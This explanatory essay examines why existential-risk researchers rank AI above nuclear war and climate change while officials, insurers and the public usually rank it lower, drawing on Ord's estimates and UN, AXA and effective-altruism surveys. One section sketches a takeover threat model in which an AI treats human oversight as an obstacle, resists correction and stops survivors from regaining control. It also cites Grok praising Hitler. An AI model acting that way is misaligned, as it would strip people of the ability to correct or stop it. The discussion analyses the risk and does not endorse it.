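# Why Specialists and the Public Rank AI Differently Among Catastrophic Threats

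## Which groups are compared, and what does it mean to rank a threat?

Researchers, governments, companies and pollsters rank threats that could severely harm humanity as a whole, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), and their rankings differ. People who study threats to humanity's survival often rank AI first. Security experts, business leaders and the general public have usually ranked something else first, such as climate change, war or misinformation, although AI rose in several of these groups' rankings in 2026 surveys.

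Two results illustrate the gap. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each threat would cause a catastrophe within a hundred years that permanently ruined humanity's prospects. He put AI at 1 in 10, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. He discussed these figures in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. It estimated that 42% of US adults would pick nuclear war and 4% would pick AI, which came last of the five threats named.

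Ord and the respondents were answering different questions, and Ord is one person with an unusual job. Their answers may still contradict each other, as they seem to, but judging that requires knowing who is ranking the threats and what exactly they are ranking.

### The groups

Existential-risk researchers study threats to humanity's survival. Their field is young and small. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched a large catalogue of scholarly work for documents that use the field's two main terms. They found around ten from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023. Most of the research comes from the US and the UK, and a small set of authors wrote many of the articles. Many people in the field have ties to effective altruism, a movement Ord helped to found, whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good.

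AI researchers build or study AI systems, and most of them do not work on existential risk. The word "expert" is used for both AI researchers and existential risk specialists, so headlines about what experts fear can leave readers unsure which group is meant.

Superforecasters are generalists who have accurately answered earlier forecasting questions, mostly short-range ones and many about geopolitics and economics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and specialists argued for four months about threats to humanity.

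Security experts and officials work in ministries, armed forces, intelligence services and research institutes on threats to states and their citizens. Business leaders are the executives and directors whom survey organisations ask about risks to the world and to their firms. The general public is everyone, and pollsters survey it using samples weighted to match the population.

These groups overlap, and their membership is not random. A person who already fears AI has more reason than others to pursue a career in existential risk, and perhaps more reason to answer a survey about it. Selection effects are distortions that arise because people who join a field or answer a survey differ from those who do not.

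### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Because the definition covers more than extinction, a permanent worldwide dictatorship could count as an existential catastrophe even with billions of people alive under it, and so could a permanent collapse of civilisation.

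The word "extinction" is too broad to define the threat. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will cease to support life, so the catastrophe would be dying out early. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come long before the deaths. If warming passed a point of no return this century and civilisation collapsed three centuries later, he would count it as a catastrophe of this century. People answering an online poll are unlikely to date catastrophes this way.

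A global catastrophe is an event that does severe harm worldwide without necessarily ending humanity. Jehn and colleagues note that some definitions require the death of a significant fraction of all humans, while others also include a great loss of well-being. The forecasting tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. An event that killed 900 million people within five years would count as a catastrophe under this definition but leave some seven billion survivors. Covid-19 fell far short of both thresholds, although Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, says it may have killed more than 25 million people.

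### The kinds of data

Most evidence on how the public, officials and executives rank threats comes from risk-perception surveys, in which people pick, rank or rate threats from a list, usually without estimating probabilities. The simplest version is the top-pick question, in which respondents may name only one or a few threats as the greatest. Even people who find every threat alarming have to choose among them.

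Asking respondents to pick one threat leaves out how they rank the rest. In the 2023 poll, 4% picked AI, and that figure would be the same whether every other respondent ranked AI second or last. One of the people behind the poll conceded in the discussion after its publication that the order might have been different if respondents had rated each threat separately. Some respondents may also have named the threat that people on their side of politics ought to worry about. Democrats chose climate change far more often than Republicans did, and Republicans leaned towards nuclear war.

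Giving respondents a list of threats also affects their answers. In planning a British study in 2024, Rethink Priorities observed that people can select a risk from a list that they had never considered before. An open question, which respondents answer in their own words, avoids this problem, but it can miss threats that they would consider serious if someone mentioned them.

Ratings also show how people see the threats they would rank lower, because respondents score each threat separately, but it can be unclear what the scores measure. In 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 18% were very concerned, with another 28% somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities objected that "concerned" could mean that respondents think the outcome is probable, that they think it would be dreadful, or that the thought of it makes them anxious.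 So it asked separate questions about likelihood and about worry in daily life. It estimated that 72% of US adults worry about the negative effects of AI only a little or not at all. The worry question covered all negative effects, not only extinction, so this estimate does not refute YouGov's figure, but it suggests that people express much of their "concern" when a pollster raises the subject.

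In a probability estimate, a respondent states the chance that a defined event will happen by a given date. These estimates carry the most information, because researchers can derive a ranking from them but can't recover the probabilities from a ranking alone. Ord gave numbers for roughly this reason, since a reader who hears only that a risk is "serious" can't tell whether the writer means one in a million or something far higher.

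Numerical estimates can look more reliable than they are, however. Ord calls his own estimates subjective and meant them to convey the right order of magnitude. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback", so nobody can check such estimates soon. With untrained respondents, the wording of a question can affect the answers more than anything else does. The tournament's organisers also questioned members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%. They then showed people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. Probably neither figure reflects a settled opinion.

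People often mistake poll percentages for probabilities. The 42% for nuclear war in the 2023 poll is a share of people, not a probability. One reader compared the poll's figures with those of Metaculus, a forecasting website, by subtracting one set from the other. But the 46% for AI on Metaculus was the probability that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. The pollsters replied that the raw numbers can't be compared, though the rankings might be. AI ranked first on Metaculus and last in the poll.

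### When two rankings conflict

Two rankings of threats can contradict each other only if both groups ranked the same list by the same quantity, such as likelihood, deaths or the chance of extinction. Both groups must also have judged the threats over the same period and understood each item to mean the same thing.

The comparison between Ord and the US respondents fails most of these tests. Ord estimated the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from natural ones at 1 in 10,000, while the poll had a single entry for a pandemic. He was estimating the chance of any permanent loss of humanity's potential within a hundred years, while the respondents were choosing a cause of extinction with no time limit.

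People's answers depend partly on the time period they are asked about. In the same poll, an estimated 9% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for fifty years. Only the period changed between these two questions, so the difference is easier to attribute to it. YouGov, which set no time limit, found that 44% thought extinction very or somewhat likely, but it also used a different answer scale, so the increase from 22% to 44% can't be attributed entirely to the lack of a time limit.

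The meaning of "AI" is harder to establish. A respondent might be thinking of job losses, fake videos, autonomous weapons or loss of control, in which advanced AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. Even a careful author can leave the meaning unclear. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, could not tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covered only systems that seize power for themselves, or also systems that obey a malicious owner.

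Rankings also go out of date. Ord's 2020 table gave climate change and nuclear war the same existential risk, but he has since judged that the climate risk has fallen and the nuclear risk has risen.

Ord and the American public may well disagree all the same. These two sets of figures are just too badly matched to establish it.

### One person, three rankings

The point about quantities is clearer in an example that involves no disagreement. Marta, an imaginary woman, has fixed beliefs about three threats. The table shows her probabilities for the period up to 2100, and all the numbers are invented.

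| Threat | Serious harm in many countries | More than 10% of humans dead within five years | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| AI | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 5% | 0.1% |

If a pollster asks Marta which threat is most likely to do serious harm, she picks misinformation. If the question is about mass death, she picks nuclear war, and if it is about extinction, she picks AI. Three pollsters could therefore report three different "greatest threats" even though her views had not changed. If they had asked her only to name the greatest threat, her answer would have depended on which of these measures she took "greatest" to mean.

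Marta's answers can change again with the time horizon. If she believes that nobody will build an AI system capable of causing extinction before 2050, her figure for extinction by AI over the next ten years is close to zero, and nuclear war moves to the top of the last column as well.

The superforecasters in the tournament did reverse their order in this way. Their median forecasts were a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would cause a global catastrophe by 2100 and about a 2% chance that AI would. For extinction, they put AI roughly ten times higher than nuclear weapons.

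When existential-risk researchers rank AI above nuclear war and a sample of voters or executives ranks it below, the difference has four possible explanations. The groups may assign different probabilities to the same AI catastrophe. They may be considering different time periods. They may disagree about how bad the outcome would be, or about how much more extinction should weigh than a disaster that most people survive. Or they may mean different things by "AI risk".

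## Why do existential-risk researchers usually put AI first?

### The 2008 survey

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that Bostrom directed, held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks. Scholars from many disciplines attended. The topics in the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* range from nuclear terrorism and pandemics to nanotechnology and exploding stars. In an informal survey, the organisers asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median answers.

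| Threat | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

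For extinction, AI tied for first place with weapons made by molecular nanotechnology, a still hypothetical way of building things atom by atom. At the lowest threshold, a million deaths, AI ranked seventh of eight, below nuclear terrorism. But the median estimate for AI was the same for extinction as for a billion deaths, whereas the estimate for nuclear war fell tenfold and that for a natural pandemic fell a hundredfold. Participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, though this inference is rough because medians don't show individual answers.

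Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. They did not state how many people answered. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, which could have raised the medians. The list also omitted climate change, although several participants wrote in climate disasters, along with totalitarian world government. The survey therefore can't show that the field ranked AI above climate change in 2008. In EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, Bostrom put nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics and despotism high among potential near- to medium-term catastrophes.

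### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the highest risk on unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests), at 1 in 10. He puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. He gives lower odds to natural threats such as a supervolcano (1 in 10,000), an asteroid or comet (1 in a million) and an exploding star (1 in a billion). His total for all causes is 1 in 6.

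Ord explained the AI figure to Wiblin and colleagues as the product of two guesses. He saw a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they did, a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future. If the second guess were 5% instead, the AI risk would be 1 in 40, slightly below Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, and AI would no longer rank first. The second guess would have to be 0.2% to bring AI down to the level of nuclear war.

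These numbers are Ord's own judgement. When he discusses each threat, he reports figures that scientists endorse, such as the odds of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth, but he kept his own guesses separate, in the table. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not expect his few pages on a risk to compel readers to accept his number.

Ord has since said that he usually rounded his estimates to the nearest factor of ten. At that precision, the threefold gap between AI and engineered pandemics means little. The hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war is too large to be explained by rounding, although his judgement could still be wrong.

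Ord also assumes in these figures that people will respond to the risks. He expects near misses and visible progress in AI and biotechnology to alarm people into acting. If humanity kept mostly ignoring the dangers, he would put the total risk at about 1 in 3.

In February 2024 Ord reviewed what had changed since he wrote the book. He lowered the climate risk because emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios, and because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming less likely. He raised the nuclear risk because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms-control treaty between Russia and the US was due to expire two years later, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work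 on nuclear peace, had pulled out.

Ord saw some changes that raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others that lowered them. Vaccine development had become much faster, but language models could help malicious people learn to make pathogens. The AI systems he had in mind when writing his book were trained to beat opponents in games, with no information about human values. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, and they are not inherently agents, meaning systems that act in pursuit of a goal. The race among the world's largest companies to develop AI raised the risk, though governments had also started to pay attention. Ord gave no new estimates because none of the old ones had changed much on his rough scale.

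His point about agents is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2024. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes how AI companies are trying to build a "digital worker" that can take on open-ended projects.

### Priorities in effective altruism

Effective altruists, a group that overlaps with existential-risk researchers, rank causes mainly by how much good extra effort would do. People often quote these rankings as if they measured danger.

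Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, analysed about 1,850 responses from people involved in effective altruism. Respondents rated each cause on a five-point scale from no resources at all to top priority. AI risks were a top priority for 35% and global health and poverty for 30%. About 70% put each at or near the top, so even in this movement AI shares first place. Only 15% made biosecurity a top priority. Climate change divided respondents, with 35% rating it at or near the top and 38% giving it some resources or none. Global health was clearly ahead in 2015, but AI has climbed steadily since.

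The most involved members of the effective altruism community rate AI higher than other members do, and they rate climate change and global health lower. According to Ballan's summary of the survey results, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, engagement is by far the strongest predictor of priorities. Respondents who rated AI highly also tended to disagree that the movement should defer to mainstream experts. Perhaps people who spend more time with the arguments come to accept them, or perhaps those who reject them gradually leave, but a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

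Support for nuclear security fell between 2020 and 2024, although Ord judged in that period that nuclear risk had risen. The survey is therefore hard to read as a ranking of dangers.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, ranks problems by how large, neglected and solvable they are. Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reprinted the list in January. Power-seeking AI systems came first and extreme power concentration second, followed by engineered pandemics, a group of emerging challenges, great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and, in ninth place, climate change. The second entry is also largely about AI, since the fear is that a small group could use it to seize power and keep it. Nuclear weapons no longer have their own entry. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains that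 80,000 Hours now treats them as part of great power conflict. Nanotechnology weapons, which tied with AI in 2008, have no entry either, which suggests that researchers can rank a speculative technology very high and later turn their attention elsewhere.

80,000 Hours ranks climate change ninth, though it expects warming to cause many millions of avoidable deaths. Climate change ranks low partly because so many people already work on it. Efforts to prevent engineered pandemics receive $1–2 billion a year, about one five-hundredth of what climate change receives. 80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that its order is wrong in some ways. Since April 2025 it has focused on AI and stopped actively investigating unrelated problems, so the lower places depend largely on older research. The list gives Ord little independent support, because 80,000 Hours draws mainly on researchers and advisers in effective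 altruism, AI and existential risk, and Ord has been one of its trustees since it began.

### Natural hazards and the record of survival

The argument behind these rankings starts with the risk from natural hazards. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If these hazards had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about 1 in 500 million.

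Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this reasoning to estimate a ceiling on the risk. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ per year, which makes the probability of surviving *t* years e^(−μ*t*). At a rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. A less strict test excludes any rate that would have given humanity less than a 1 in 10 chance of lasting that long. That puts the ceiling at 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 1 in 870 a century. If the record goes back two million years, to the origin of the genus *Homo*, the same test gives a ceiling of about 1 in 8,700 a century.

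Nobody would be here to do this sum if humanity had died out, so the long record might show only that our ancestors were lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by modelling how long a species takes to become able to date fossils. In their simplest model, the correction raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two. If the extinction rate were very high, the few species that survived to develop science would have done so early and would look back on a short history. This reply fails if science takes a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years to develop, because then every observer sees a long history whatever the risk. The researchers found that implausible, since biological and cultural change always involves some chance.

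Seth Baum, a risk researcher whose work appears in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field's evidence, raises a different objection. He argues that the record describes people who did not depend on modern civilisation, which has its own weaknesses that a natural disaster could expose. Ord answers that modern people also have antibiotics, quarantine and a far wider spread across the globe, though he admits that it is hard to be sure how these changes balance out. But his ceiling on natural risk, around 1 in 10,000 a century, would have to be a thousand times too low for nature to match AI at the top of his table.

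The record provides no evidence about threats that our ancestors did not face. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues name climate change and nuclear and biological warfare as examples, and AI is clearly another. So the first step of the argument explains why the field worries more about human inventions than about asteroids, but not why it puts AI above nuclear war.

### Nuclear war and climate change

Existential-risk researchers usually put AI first partly because they think nuclear war and climate change could kill enormous numbers of people, but see few ways either could kill everyone.

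The main way nuclear war could become an existential catastrophe is through a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. Xia and colleagues, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins review, estimate that more than five billion people could die after a war between Russia and the US. Reisner and colleagues model the soot differently and predict milder effects. Even the higher estimate leaves billions of people alive. Ord says there is no known scientific pathway from all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, and no solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilisation.

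But his claim was about current arsenals, which in 2024 he thought would probably grow, perhaps by a lot. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins agree that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but add that it would badly damage humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

For climate change, 80,000 Hours relies on the IPCC's latest assessment, whose worst scenarios involve about 6°C of warming and leave most of the Earth habitable. It also argues that 5°C of warming would reduce maize yields near the equator by about 24%, which could cause famine there, but would probably raise wheat yields in temperate regions by about 18%. Both changes are small compared with the roughly 200% increase in crop yields since 1961.

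When Ord began his research, he expected to show fairly easily that climate change posed little existential risk, but it was harder than he thought. He could set aside a runaway greenhouse effect that boils away the oceans because, according to a paper in *Nature*, carbon dioxide alone can't cause one. Scientists were less sure about a "moist greenhouse", which might still warm the planet by about 40°C.

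Luke Kemp and colleagues argue in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers have left the worst outcomes of climate change dangerously unexplored. If they are right, the lack of a path to collapse in IPCC reports is weak evidence that none exists, because few people have looked for one. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the possible break-up of low-lying cloud at very high carbon dioxide levels, which Schneider and colleagues modelled as adding another 8°C, though they stress the uncertainty. Ord's 2024 revisions partly answer this concern. Lower emissions and a narrower range of climate sensitivity make such extreme conditions less likely, but they don't establish how societies would fare under them.

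### Engineered pathogens

Ord rates engineered pandemics hundreds of times more dangerous than natural ones, mainly because people who design a pathogen can aim to kill everyone. A natural disease does not benefit from killing all its hosts, since it needs them to spread. Ord does not think much of the risk comes from laboratories that modify diseases for research, because the results are only somewhat worse than the wild versions. He worries more about weapons programmes and groups that want to kill everyone. Such groups are rare, but one example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to weaponise anthrax and carried out nerve-agent attacks.

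80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine someone releasing ten diseases at once, each as infectious as measles and as deadly as Ebola, with no symptoms for the first three months. Almost everyone would be infected before anyone knew. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a more recent worry about "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them, because human, animal and plant immune systems would probably fail to stop them.

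It is still very hard for a disease to reach every island and research station. Millett and Snyder-Beattie judged extinction caused mainly by an engineered pathogen to be extremely unlikely, though they did not rule it out. Snyder-Beattie also wrote the paper on natural extinction with Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. Ord's figure includes outcomes short of extinction, which explains some of the difference, but colleagues who share the same argument about natural risks can evidently still disagree widely about biological ones. The argument allows for this because a threat whose risk is not limited by the historical record may be very dangerous or hardly dangerous.

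### AI systems with goals of their own

AI ranks above pathogens partly because of what could happen after an initial disaster. To cause extinction, a catastrophe has to reach virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and defeat whatever the survivors do in response. A capable AI system with goals of its own could detect survivors' attempts to regain control and act to stop them, whereas a virus or soot in the upper atmosphere cannot deliberately target survivors or their food stores.

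An AI system could cause a catastrophe without hating anyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a system that treats human oversight as an obstacle and reshapes the Earth's environment for its own purposes, killing people because it is indifferent to them. Ord argues that humans, rather than orangutans, control the planet's future because of human intelligence and the ability to cooperate, and that people may lose that control if they create something more intelligent. By his definition, losing it would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

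80,000 Hours argues that companies may fail to make AI systems follow instructions because developers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line. They adjust trillions of numbers until the outputs look right, and they can't tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. In July 2025, for example, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Hitler after engineers told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

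The Grok case supports only part of the premise. It shows that developers can fail to get the behaviour they want, but a chatbot posting abuse is very different from a system that pursues a plan and resists correction. Ord's view of language models gives some support to both sides, since he thinks they have learned plenty about human ethics but still need to be made to care about it.

The premise also depends on AI becoming far more capable than people in all areas. 80,000 Hours concedes that AI might instead become brilliant in a few areas, such as mathematics, but remain unable to do so many other tasks that economic growth would not speed up much. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that many research leaders consider AI catastrophes of this kind highly unlikely.

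Defenders of this ranking can answer that they don't need to show that an AI catastrophe is likely. If the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is 1 in 1,000, even a 1% chance from AI is enough to put AI ahead. The arithmetic is correct, but it requires researchers to tell 1% from 0.1% for an event without precedent. They can estimate natural risks from the number of centuries humanity has survived, and they can model the smoke a nuclear war would produce. For loss of control over AI, they have analogies with humans' dominance over other apes, the behaviour of existing systems, and arguments about what more capable systems would do. AI's first place therefore depends on the premise with the weakest evidence. Critics see this as a reason to discount the estimate, while defenders think nobody can dismiss the threat when nobody can measure it.

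### Dissent within the field

Some existential-risk researchers object to ranking AI, war and climate change as separate threats, because doing so assumes that a catastrophe would have one main cause, which they doubt.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a combination of threats could drive humanity extinct, since many seem unlikely to wipe it out alone but could trigger or worsen others. Past mass extinctions support this view. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck a planet already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions in India. At the end of the Permian period, some 250 million years ago, warming, ocean acidification and a loss of oxygen in the water reinforced one another.

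Kemp and colleagues argue, as part of their case in *Climate Endgame*, that climate change may aggravate other global threats, which an estimate of its direct damage alone leaves out. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza start from a more sceptical position in *Existential Risk Due to Ecosystem Collapse* (2018). They think civilisation would survive the loss of biodiversity except in unlikely circumstances, such as the loss of 90% of it, and they see more danger in the connections between environmental stresses. Baum's objection about natural hazards is related, because he asks how fragile the affected society is.

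Ord accepts some of this. He treats war between great powers as a "risk factor", something that raises the chance of other catastrophes, and estimates that it adds more than one percentage point to existential risk over the next century. His estimate for nuclear war as a direct cause is a tenth of a percentage point. War therefore adds at least ten times as much risk when he counts its effects on other catastrophes, which his table of direct causes leaves out.

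But counting indirect effects would not necessarily lower AI's rank. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could affect every other problem on its list, and Ord thinks that language models may already be making it easier to engineer a pandemic. The dissenters have given good reasons to distrust the hundredfold gap in estimated risk between AI and nuclear war or climate change. They have not produced a rival ranking, and may not want to, since they object to listing hazards separately.

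## Where do security experts, officials and business leaders put AI?

Two surveys from the autumn of 2026 show very different rankings of AI among officials and business people. Respondents to a United Nations (UN) survey ranked it 12th of 28 risks, while a panel made up mostly of employees of the French insurer AXA ranked it first of 20. Neither ranking measures the chance of human extinction, the outcome that drives existential-risk researchers' rankings.

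### Officials, executives and academics in the UN's survey

The UN's second *Global Risk Report*, released on 15 September 2026, draws on about 1,300 responses from people in government, business, civil society, academia and international organisations across 155 countries. The survey ran from 19 February to 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). Respondents rated each risk for likelihood and severity, and judged how soon it might happen and how ready international institutions were to handle it.

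In the first of the survey's two editions, the United Nations (2024) combined ratings of likelihood and severity into an importance score, and "AI and frontier tech" ranked 17th. The table's 2026 rankings come from a report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026), and the changes in rank it lists match the 2024 ranking.

| Risk | Importance score, 2024 | Place, 2024 | Place, 2026 |
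|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 37.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Large-scale war | 32.6 | 10 | 4 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 | 17 | 12 |
| Biorisks | 32.3 | 11 | 19 |
| New pandemic | 32.1 | 12 | 20 |

AI could have risen five places without much change in its score. In 2024 it was 1.1 points behind the risk in 12th place, on a list where scores ran from 37.2 down to 23.4. Two of the risks it overtook, biorisks and pandemics, were also falling. The sample changed too, from about 1,100 people in 136 countries to 1,300 in 155, so some of the change in ranking may come from different people answering. Still, the UN lists a sharp rise in concern about AI among its main findings, so AI's score probably did go up.

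Some news coverage, including allAfrica (2026), put war at the top of respondents' fears, though it ranked fourth for importance. War's biggest rise was in imminence, where it climbed 16 places to fifth. About 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76% within seven years. War was also the only risk in the top six on all four of the UN's measures: importance, imminence, links with other risks and lack of preparation. It could arguably be called the leading fear, but climate inaction ranked first for importance, the measure closest to an ordinary ranking of threats.

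In the 2024 survey, AI ranked low even though many respondents expected it to cause harm soon. The UN asked when each risk would have a significant negative impact on a substantial portion of humanity. AI was the risk respondents most often placed between 2025 and 2031, at 42%, just ahead of a new pandemic at 41%. But most respondents thought several of the risks ranked above AI were already having that impact, including misinformation (84%) and climate inaction (70%). People who think a harm is already happening will rate it as very likely, which raises its importance score.

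A high severity rating can't make up much of this difference, because any rating scale has a top score. A respondent who thinks AI might kill everyone can give it the maximum, but a risk that would kill millions may get the maximum too. In 2024 the first risk on the list scored only 1.6 times as much as the last. Ord's estimates for AI and climate change differ a hundredfold, which is more than a scale like this can show.

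The UN's list also splits the possible harms of AI across several entries. Respondents who fear that AI will help a small group seize power could choose "tech-driven power concentration", which came 19th in 2024, and those who fear AI-written propaganda could choose misinformation, which came third. Concern about power concentration also rose sharply by 2026. AI's 12th place therefore probably understates how much these respondents worry about it.

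AI ranks higher in some parts of the world than in others. In 2024 it was in the top ten in two of the UN's seven regions: Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and North Africa and Western Asia. By 2026 it had entered the top ten in Europe and North America, which the UN counts as one region.

The UN's main findings for 2026 don't compare officials with executives and academics. In 2024 the UN stated that all stakeholder groups agreed on the most pressing risks, and it published separate rankings only by region. The groups may still have disagreed about risks in the middle of the list, where AI was. The UN's figures therefore describe a mixed international elite and don't show whether diplomats are more or less worried about AI than company directors.

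Respondents had little faith that international institutions could cope. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) ranks AI 24th of the 28 risks for preparedness and cybersecurity breakdown 26th.

### AXA's experts and the public

AXA's survey allows a direct comparison between specialists and the public because both groups did the same task. According to the French magazine L'ADN (2026), the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 4,345 experts in 62 countries and territories and nationally representative samples totalling 24,000 adults in 19 countries between 14 May and 24 June 2026. Each person ranked five risks from the same list of 20 by their potential impact over the next five to ten years.

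In Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), experts ranked "AI and big data" first for the first time since the series began, up from fourth in 2025. Among the public it rose from seventh to second, behind climate change, which came first in every age group. The table compares the experts' top ten risks for 2026 with the same risks' 2025 rankings, which Atlas Magazine (2025) published.

| Risk | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 |
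|---|---|---|
| AI and big data | 4 | 1 |
| Climate change | 1 | 2 |
| Geopolitical instability | 2 | 3 |
| Cyber risks | 3 | 4 |
| Energy risks | 8 | 5 |
| Social tensions and movements | 5 | 6 |
| Social fragmentation | Not on the list | 7 |
| Financial stability | 9 | 8 |
| Macroeconomic risks | 7 | 9 |
| Natural resources and biodiversity | 6 | 10 |

AI made its biggest jump among experts in 2023, from 14th to fourth, and then stayed fourth for three years. L'ADN connects the jump with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and with an open letter of March 2023 in which researchers and technology executives called for a pause in developing the most powerful models. A few weeks after the letter, 64% of AXA's experts and 70% of the public thought it necessary to halt AI research, though the experts still ranked three other risks above AI.

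AXA employs 89% of the experts on this panel, and the rest come from its professional networks. For the previous edition, Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) put AXA's share at 82%, mainly people in risk management, and most of the others worked in finance. AXA's *Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) calls the panel "insurance experts". They assess risks for a living, but probably few of them study AI or threats to humanity's survival. Colleagues may also read the same briefings and hear the same talks, which would make the panel's 4,345 answers less independent of one another.

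In 2026, Ipsos and AXA also altered the survey panel, cut the list from 25 risks to 20 and added social fragmentation. L'ADN therefore advises caution in comparing the years. Respondents can choose only five risks, so anyone who would have chosen a removed risk has to choose another. The public's growing concern about AI doesn't show whether the shorter list led more respondents to choose AI, because the public had the new list too.

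The new list probably doesn't explain the whole rise. AI ranked first in 2026, and the three risks that led in 2025 followed in the same order. If the changes to the list had shifted many choices, that order would probably have changed too. The UN's respondents also became more worried about AI between 2024 and 2026, and they had 28 risks to rate both times.

AXA warned that events may also have influenced the answers, according to Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026). During the fieldwork, tension in the Middle East was pushing up energy prices, people feared outbreaks of Ebola and hantavirus, and Western Europe had heatwaves. The fires and droughts of July and August came too late to affect the answers. AI's lead could be short. Since 2018, climate change had lost first place among experts only once before, to pandemics in 2020, and it returned to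 the top the next year.

Climate change is the public's "top risk" even though only a small minority ranked it first (18% of people aged 65 and over, and 13% of those under 45). It leads because the other votes are split among 19 alternatives. Brice Teinturier of Ipsos made a similar point about the experts, saying that climate change can drop to second place while people still worry about it.

The remaining difference between AXA's experts and the public may have more to do with climate change than with AI. About the same share of each group felt vulnerable to AI in daily life, 65% of experts and 67% of the public, so the public doesn't seem relaxed about AI. For climate change, the figures were 63% and 76%. People outside the insurance business may feel more exposed to climate change than people inside it, or may say so more readily. These shares are only a rough guide, because at least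 the public's climate figure leaves out everyone who had not picked that risk.

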